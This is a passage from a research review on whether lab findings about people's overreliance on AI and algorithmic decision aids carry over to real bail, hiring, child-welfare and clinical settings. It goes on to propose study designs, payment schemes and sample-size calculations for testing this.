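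For more than a year, the system sometimes calculated scores from wrong inputs, for example by treating a family's past contacts with the authorities as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and classed a score shown to screeners as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one.

The screeners investigated about 45% of all calls in the study. They investigated 66% of calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Some of these calls may have deserved investigation for other reasons, so the 57% is not an overreliance rate.

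Screeners were better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results suggest that these were good decisions. More than half of the investigated calls with a score that was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in this range. Screeners showed no clear sign of compensating for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

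It is less clear that the screeners noticed the errors. A call about a child with a long history of neglect may sound alarming whatever the score, so a screener who ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among all calls that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

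This result is hard to reconcile with the rise in investigations of such calls, from 58% to 71%, after the tool was introduced. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, something else must have caused at least part of the increase. The tool may have prompted screeners to look more carefully at the records, or there may have been too few badly underestimated calls to reveal the score's influence.

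### Whether the level of overreliance transfers

The four sets of records measure disagreement with the aid in different ways, and researchers judged the overrides by different standards.

| Decision | Disagreement with the aid | Standard for a good override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 18% of recommendations overridden | Less misconduct at the same release rate | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
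| Sentencing | More than half of recommended alternatives to prison not used | Less reoffending | No clear fall in reoffending, but judges had other goals |
| Hiring | 22% of possible exceptions made | Longer stay in the job | Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner |
| Child welfare | 34% of calls labelled mandatory not investigated | Agreement with the recalculated score, and services after an investigation | Screeners often compensated for scores that were too low |

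None of these percentages can be compared with an overreliance rate from an experiment, because an override rate counts good and bad overrides together. For example, hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. Suppose that 10 of 100 warnings matter, and that a doctor dismisses 85, including two of those ten. The doctor has handled 91 of the 100 warnings correctly and acted on only 7 of the 90 unnecessary ones, an overreliance rate of 8%. The override rate of 85% could still be mistaken for extreme distrust.

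Calculating the 8% requires someone, such as a pharmacist, to review the cases and decide which warnings mattered. Logs of clinicians' responses to an AI system need the same kind of review. If the system shows its advice immediately, the log also lacks the clinician's judgment before seeing the advice, so researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

Real use and the laboratory can be compared directly when the same people handle the same cases in both. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with other mammograms. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and their results varied less from person to person there.

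This comparison measured skill at reading mammograms, not reliance on advice. But the plain overreliance rate depends on both, so lower skill in the laboratory would raise the rate there even if the radiologists resisted wrong advice equally well in both places. Laboratory conditions do not always reduce skill, however. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists read chest X-rays about as accurately in their experiment as the original radiologists had in the hospital.

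There is no good evidence that the level of overreliance found in the laboratory carries over to real use. The records do not contain an overreliance rate, and the two comparisons with radiologists give conflicting results even for unaided accuracy.

### Whether the direction of effects transfers

There is better evidence for the most basic effect, that people's decisions move towards the advice they receive. In the bail study, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. According to McKay's account of this research in *Who decides?* (2025), the recommendations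 changed judges' decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same.

People can keep following a tool even after its recommendations change sharply. In June 2017, the tool that US immigration officers use for detention decisions stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain people, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

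Green and Chen had crowdworkers predict what defendants would do, with or without a risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite this kind of work as evidence that people with a score may do better than people without one but worse than the score alone. Most of the bail judges also did worse than the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite such experiments as evidence that people's use of scores can widen racial gaps, and court records partly support this. An earlier study by Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In the Virginia courts that the scores influenced most, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

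But the call screeners in Allegheny County showed no such pattern, so giving people risk scores does not always produce a racial gap. The racial gaps among crowdworkers and judges may also have had different causes. Crowdworkers may hold stereotypes, while gaps between courts in Kentucky arose partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

The effect of accountability transfers less well from the laboratory to real use. In experiments, students who had to account for their decisions made fewer errors with automated aids. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections, a natural form of accountability. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon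 afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The two kinds of accountability reward different behaviour. Students who expect to explain their answers do best by getting them right. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a harmless one who stayed in jail, so a judge who wants to avoid blame has a reason to detain people. The election evidence is consistent with the laboratory finding, but anyone using that finding to predict the judges' behaviour would have expected better decisions.

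### Whether the ranking of designs transfers

Rankings of explanation methods can fail to transfer even between two online tasks. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca et al., 2020) compared two ways of explaining an AI's judgment about whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. One showed four pictures of plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

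In the proxy task, 183 crowdworkers looked at the explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use such tasks to test whether people understand an AI system. In the decision task, 102 other crowdworkers saw the same pictures and judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
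|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: AI's decision predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: share who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

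People predicting the AI's answer preferred the pictures, while people making a decision preferred the ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The ratings were also a poor guide to overreliance. In the decision task, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates, but they also accepted more of its wrong answers (52% compared with 37%). The proxy task's ratings favored showing similar plates, the version that led to less overreliance, but only by luck, since people in that task predicted the AI's answers equally well with both versions.

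A further experiment suggests that the ranking can change even when the task stays the same. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the pictures, as the crowdworkers in the proxy task did. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants consider the explanations more carefully. These participants may also have differed from the crowdworkers in other ways.

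Specialists could rank the two versions differently again. Crowdworkers without the AI got 46% of these yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing, so they knew little that would help them question the AI's answers. A dietitian, by contrast, can tell when an ingredient is missing from a list.

*Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ten dental specialists used an AI system that classifies photographs of mouth lesions. One version showed all its information at once, and the other revealed it in steps, which the researchers hoped would make people think and so reduce overreliance. Instead, the average weight of advice rose from 0.10 to 0.14. With ten participants, the difference could easily be noise, and greater reliance may have been an improvement if the extra weight went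 to good advice.

The specialists' comments are more informative than the numbers. They said they would consult such a system mainly for difficult cases. One senior clinician explained that a real diagnosis also depends on the patient's age and whether they smoke or wear braces. An experiment that makes specialists use an AI for every photograph may therefore rank two interfaces mostly on cases where the specialists wouldn't use either one at work.

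### Whether the ranking of people transfers

An employer might also use a laboratory test to find the staff who will work well with an AI aid. Mammography experiments suggest that experienced specialists resist wrong advice better than beginners. In the bail study, however, the judges who improved on the algorithm had about the same years of experience as the others, and similar demographics and political affiliation. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

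These results may reflect the tasks more than the settings. A radiologist can learn from years of biopsy results, while a bail judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved after release. Judges may therefore learn less from experience. Testing the ranking would require giving the same judges written cases and checking whether those who did best on them also did best in court. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they decide but did not give them such a test.

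### Why records often suggest too little reliance

Bail judges and hiring managers often overrode aids that outperformed them, and judges in Virginia rejected most recommendations for an alternative to prison. Experiments that plant errors in an aid's advice more often find that people accept too much of it. Several differences between the settings could explain this.

AI aids usually make errors less often in real use than in the laboratory. Suppose someone accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice in both settings. The table shows the results over 100 decisions.

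| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in many experiments | 20 | 12 |
| 10% | 5 | 18 |

The same person mostly overrelies in the experiment and mostly underrelies at work. This follows from arithmetic if people stay equally watchful when errors are rare. None of the studies of real decisions varied how often the AI was wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately showing screeners wrong scores in a field trial would be unethical.

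Another difference is that the correct answer often stays unknown in real use. A screener who wrongly dismisses a call because of a low score may never learn of the mistake, and neither may a researcher. Records therefore make harmful overrides easier to find than blind acceptance. To test part of this explanation, Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved. The judges' overrides still looked harmful on average, so missing outcomes alone don't account for the finding.

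Seeing only some outcomes may also mislead decision-makers. The less skilled bail judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra caution had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate. Participants get a more balanced picture of their errors in an experiment that reports the right answer after each question.

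People at work may also know something that the aid does not, and this explanation has been tested the most directly. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the decisions of each group of judges, using only the information that both the judges and the original software had. The most skilled judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, so they must have been using other information well. The less skilled judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, which suggests that the other information only made their decisions more erratic.

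In the researchers' survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. Hoffman and colleagues' comparison with passed-over applicants is also evidence that most overrides do not rest on superior knowledge. Extra knowledge seems to have helped the call screeners more, perhaps because they could look up the correct records when a score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners who start with the tool will do as well.

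Evidence from courts mostly suggests that having to answer for the results makes professionals more willing to rely on an aid. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation to release someone protects the judge from blame if the person commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same mechanism in Virginia, where the state introduced risk scores for sex offenders so that judges could give longer sentences to those with high scores, but average sentences fell. Judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A low score may have given them the confidence to be lenient.

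Accountability can reduce reliance on AI when the people in charge dislike such reliance. Almog's freelancers, for example, expected the specialist who reviewed their work to dislike it. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what others will blame the decision-maker for. The court studies measured how judges responded to elections and recommendations, but did not test whether accountability explains the difference between courts and laboratories.

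The contrast may also come more from the kind of task than from the setting. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, as in a cockpit or a hospital, where a careful person could in principle find the right answer. Research on aversion to algorithms mostly concerns forecasts, which sometimes fail even when they are as good as possible. The studies of bail, sentencing, hiring and child welfare all concern forecasts about people, while the mazes and imaginary aliens in the overreliance experiments have answers that participants can check. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices, which they could not check, and they also gave too little weight to a much better algorithm.

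## Study designs that reduce these threats

Experiments and workplaces differ in pay, stakes, people and cases, so when their results disagree, researchers can rarely identify a single cause. They can learn more by randomly varying one of these features or by matching it to the workplace. Two sets of general advice appeared in 2026, one on paying participants and one on randomized trials of AI.

### The Incentive-Tuning framework

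After reviewing 97 crowdwork papers, Kaur and colleagues proposed five steps for deciding how to pay participants:

1. Identify the purpose of the payment, such as simulating stakes or encouraging careful reading. Fair pay is always one of the purposes.
2. Set the base pay, considering the minimum wage, the platform's recommendations, prices in similar studies and the difficulty of the task. A pilot study can show how long the task takes and whether people find the pay fair.
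3. Decide whether to add a bonus and, if so, how large it can be, what it rewards and how performance translates into money.
4. Ask participants afterwards whether the pay was fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the payment may have affected the results, and report any unintended effects.

Kaur and colleagues tried the steps on two published studies. In one, people planned trips with an AI system's help for £8 an hour plus 20 pence per accurate response. Kaur and colleagues considered paying the bonus only for right answers given when the AI was wrong, to discourage blind acceptance. They decided against it because the study measured how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have encouraged the behaviour being measured. In the other study, people gave their views on how an AI system handled hate speech. There were no right answers to reward, so Kaur and colleagues suggested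 a flat bonus for passing comprehension checks.

They also wrote a reporting template. Researchers who follow it report the purpose of the payment, the average and median amounts participants received, and the base rate with the reason for it. If there was a bonus, they also report the maximum, the measure of performance, and the rule that converted performance into money. A reader could then work out how much a right answer paid, which is impossible for the eight papers in the review that do not mention payment.

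The framework is weakest on the size of the bonus. Kaur and colleagues suggest starting from what similar studies paid and adjusting the amount after a pilot, but their review found that researchers usually don't explain how they chose those amounts. None of the steps covers explaining the bonus to participants, although only five of the 97 papers discuss this and a couple of studies paid by a different rule from the one they had announced. Nobody has tested whether the framework improves data, and Kaur and colleagues applied it to the two studies only on paper.

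### Setting the bonus above the cost of checking

The extra time it takes to check the advice is a better starting point for setting the bonus. Researchers can estimate it in a pilot by timing some people who check every recommendation and others who accept them all.

For someone who would otherwise accept all the advice, a check that catches every error pays off if the bonus times the share of wrong advice exceeds the cost of the check. In the earlier example, a 40-second check cost a crowdworker 10 cents. A nurse might need only 20 seconds, but if her time is worth $45 an hour, the check costs her 25 cents.

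| Share of advice that is wrong | Minimum bonus per right answer, crowdworker | Minimum bonus per right answer, nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.33 | $0.83 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 5% | $2.00 | $5.00 |

People who want to be right for its own sake need less than this, and people whose checks miss some errors need more.

A bonus that has no effect is hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with the value of the time a check takes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which doctors and crowdworkers received the same 10 cents for each correct final decision. For a doctor whose time is worth $100 an hour, 10 cents covers less than four seconds of checking. If overreliance persists when the bonus is clearly worth more than that time, participants are probably not just saving effort, and researchers can look for anchoring or for errors that participants cannot recognise.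 The bonus should depend on the final answer, because rewarding a visible act of checking encourages copying.

### Making pay an experimental factor

Researchers who pay all participants by the same rule cannot tell whether their results depend on that rule. They can find out by randomly assigning some participants to a flat fee and others to a bonus, in the same study and at the same time. Jain and colleagues did this only in part.

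The two groups should also earn about the same on average. Otherwise a difference between them could come from higher pay rather than from the link between pay and accuracy. Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Stone and Ziebart that dealt with this problem by comparing rewards for performance with rewards handed out at random. People whose rewards depended on performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately.

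A study that already compares two interfaces can also compare two kinds of pay without recruiting more participants. Suppose 720 people take part, 360 with each interface. If half of each group can earn a bonus, each of the four combinations has 180 people, but there are still 360 with each interface and 360 with each kind of pay. The researchers can estimate the average effects of the interface and the bonus from the same people. Telling with any confidence whether the interface works equally well under both kinds of pay would take a much larger sample.

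### Linking a professional sample to a crowd sample

The experiments with radiologists and pilots did not include crowdworkers doing the same task. A linked design gives a large crowd sample and a small professional sample the same cases, advice and instructions. The crowd sample provides a precise estimate of a design change's effect, and the professional sample shows whether professionals respond very differently.

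Including both professionals and crowdworkers in one paper is not enough if the two groups do different tasks. *Adjust for Trust* had 20 doctors per condition diagnose patients and 30 crowdworkers per condition do a task that did not require medical training, so any difference between the groups could come from the task as easily as from the profession.

Researchers can also recruit professionals on a crowdwork platform. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts, most from Prolific and a smaller number recruited directly. Participants had to report a salary above $40,000, at least a year's experience and strong professional skills. People can easily invent such details to earn the $15 paid for a task of about 26 minutes. The *Adjust for Trust* experiments guarded against this by rejecting doctors whose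 first answers were barely better than guessing. This rule avoids post-treatment bias because it uses answers given before the advice. However, it may have removed some real doctors who were bad at the task.

A small professional sample gives only a rough estimate of how often something happens. If four of twelve nurses accept a wrong recommendation, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 65%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how much AI adds to people's skills should not aim for statistical power. After trial runs with volunteers, the researchers concluded that a detailed description of how people work with the AI is more useful than a yes-or-no test.

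This advice is sensible for a study of a dozen nurses. Recordings and interviews could show that the nurses ignore part of the screen that crowdworkers depend on, which acceptance rates would not reveal. But the argument holds only if nobody needs a single clear answer from the study, and a hospital choosing between two interfaces does.

### A worked example with pay and profession

Suppose researchers want to know whether a bonus reduces overreliance, and whether it does so equally for crowdworkers and nurses. Each person reviews past hospital cases with advice from an AI system, and the outcome is whether they accept its wrong advice on one case. The researchers randomly assign a flat fee or the bonus within each group, and the true rates of accepting the wrong advice are as follows.

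| | Flat fee | Bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 40% | 30% | 10 points lower |
| Nurses | 35% | 35% | None |

The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each cell of the table is then approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (sum of *p* × (1 − *p*) over the cells compared) / *d*²,

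where *p* is the rate in a cell, *d* is the difference to detect, and 7.85 reflects the chosen error rates. To detect the effect among crowdworkers alone, *n* is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 353. A slightly more exact method gives 356, so the study needs about 360 people per group.

To detect that the bonus works differently for nurses, a study needs *n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.2275 + 0.2275) / 0.1² ≈ 710 people in each of the four cells, or 2,840 in total, including 1,420 nurses. The number per cell doubles because the comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two, and there are twice as many cells. This matches the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that testing such an interaction takes about four times the sample of a simple effect.

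Cheap crowdworkers can replace only some of the nurses. With 1,400 crowdworkers per crowdworker cell, the study would need about 480 nurses per nurse cell. Even with unlimited crowdworkers, it would need about 360, because the nurses' own rates would still be uncertain.

The guidelines set a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the required sample from 360 to about 600 people per group and from 710 to about 1,200 per cell. They also allow a looser standard for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group, so a crossed study large enough to meet the strict standard might only have to meet the looser one.

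Participants normally see several wrong recommendations, which reduces the number of people needed. The reduction is smaller than it looks, because decisions by the same person resemble each other. Researchers describe this resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 0 if one decision says nothing about that person's next one and 1 if each person always does the same thing. With *m* wrong recommendations per person, the required number of people is multiplied by

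(1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC) / *m*.

The table assumes an ICC of 0.3.

| Wrong recommendations per person | People per group, crowdworkers only | People per cell, crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 710 |
| 4 | 170 | 340 |
| 10 | 130 | 260 |
| 20 | 120 | 240 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few wrong recommendations. If the advice is wrong 10% of the time, showing ten wrong recommendations also requires 100 cases, and the biographies experiment suggests that people accept more errors as a session goes on.

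Including several wrong recommendations also helps show whether a result holds beyond one particular error. If every participant sees the same single error, the study measures only how people respond to that error, even with thousands of participants. Drawing each person's cases at random from a larger pool makes the result less dependent on any one case.

### Testing on logged real cases

About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. Researchers choose how many errors a simulated AI makes, and those errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Researchers can avoid this difference in difficulty by using past cases from a workplace, with the advice that a real AI gave or would have given and a record of each outcome.

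*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both.

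Participants judged well if they worried more about the patients who turned out to need emergency care than about the others. Compared with having no AI, they separated the two groups 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop would mean that they worried equally about both groups, and a larger drop would mean that they worried more about the patients who did not need emergency care.

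The AI had trouble with cases that participants found easy on their own. Researchers who plant errors might not think to put them in such cases, and would then miss those where an aid does the most harm. The article attributes participants' mistakes to a change in how they thought rather than a lack of effort, but the evidence for this is indirect because the study did not vary pay. The article calls the participants nurses, but 97% were students, so the results provide little evidence about experienced staff.

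Real errors can be too rare to study efficiently. If an aid is wrong in 5% of logged cases, more than a third of participants who see 20 randomly chosen cases will see no error at all. Researchers can include five errors among the 20 cases and report the results for right and wrong advice separately, but participants may then become more watchful than staff who seldom meet an error. Researchers could measure this effect by giving another group the realistic mix, but this would require a larger sample.

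### Stating in advance what a result covers

Of the 33 recommendations in the trial guidelines, those on external validity concern who took part, where, and how far the result extends. Before the study, researchers should define the target population by its expertise and AI literacy, and distinguish it from the people they can recruit. For example, the target might be hospital nurses and the sample nurses on Prolific. Afterwards, researchers should report how closely the sample matches the target population, overall and within each experimental group.

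Researchers should also measure expertise and AI literacy before assigning people to groups. In studies with fewer than 500 participants, the guidelines recommend randomizing separately within levels of these traits, so that one group does not end up with most of the experts. Researchers can also use the measurements for reweighting, although asking participants about AI first may influence how they treat its advice.

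Matching a sample to a workforce on expertise and AI literacy does not guarantee that the sample will behave like the workforce. According to the guidelines, these traits are the most likely to change the effect of AI, but the evidence is less clear. The AI Frontiers article reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI's mistakes, and the large radiology experiment had similar results.

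The guidelines also include a model sentence for stating results. It names the population and task, the assigned condition, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which more evidence is needed. For the worked example, a claim might read: "Among US nurses on Prolific who reviewed past hospital cases in one session, a bonus of $2.50 per right answer changed acceptance of wrong advice by *x* points, compared with a flat fee. Effects on live wards, with other aids or with other payments require further evidence."

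The model sentence is meant for trials that compare people with and without AI. In overreliance experiments nearly everyone has the AI, so the claim needs to include the interface or payment that differed. None of the 33 recommendations covers how to pay participants, although an appendix includes a warning that effects may not carry over to settings with different incentives or risks. Researchers could add the details from Kaur and colleagues' template to their preregistered plan. Nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

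### Objections to these designs

Few nurses are paid per right answer, so a $2.50 bonus for each one can make participants check more than people do in any workplace. The bonus group's overreliance rate therefore should not be read as a forecast. The flat-fee group's rate is not a forecast either, because these participants lack a salaried nurse's duties and accountability. Comparing the two groups still helps explain why people accept errors, because a large drop in overreliance under the bonus would mean that participants can spot the errors when they are paid to.

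The shortage of professionals is harder to get around. The *Adjust for Trust* experiments had fewer doctors than crowdworkers in each condition because too few qualified doctors were available on Prolific. Paying the 1,420 nurses in the worked example $45 an hour for half an hour each would cost about $32,000 before any bonuses, and researchers might not find that many nurses. Even with unlimited crowdworkers, a team with 60 nurses per cell could detect only a difference of about 24 points or more between the two effects. The team should report this limit before the study, because otherwise readers may take a failure to find a difference as evidence that nurses and crowdworkers respond alike.

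A $1 bonus makes checking worthwhile for a crowdworker when 10% of the advice is wrong, but not for a nurse. Paying both groups $1 would give them unequal incentives, as equal pay can in rich and poor countries. Paying nurses $2.50 would make checking worthwhile for them too, but it may be unfair, because they would receive two and a half times as much for the same answer. Kaur and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they considered paying more to people who were given harder trips to plan. Paying everyone $2.50 solves both problems but costs more. Topping up the flat-fee group's pay after the study would also be fairer, but participants who come to expect a top-up may stop believing what they are told about bonuses.

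No single study can vary everything that might matter. For example, researchers would need about 11,000 people to test whether a different interface would change the gap between nurses and crowdworkers in the worked example by ten points.

Separate teams can divide this work if they use the same tasks. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomized studies of AI and collected solutions that include standardized task libraries and evaluation software with recorded versions. One team could then test crowdworkers and another could test nurses on the same cases with the same aid. The second team would also need to repeat one of the first team's crowdworker groups. Otherwise, a change in the instructions or in people's familiarity with AI since the first study could look like a difference between professions.
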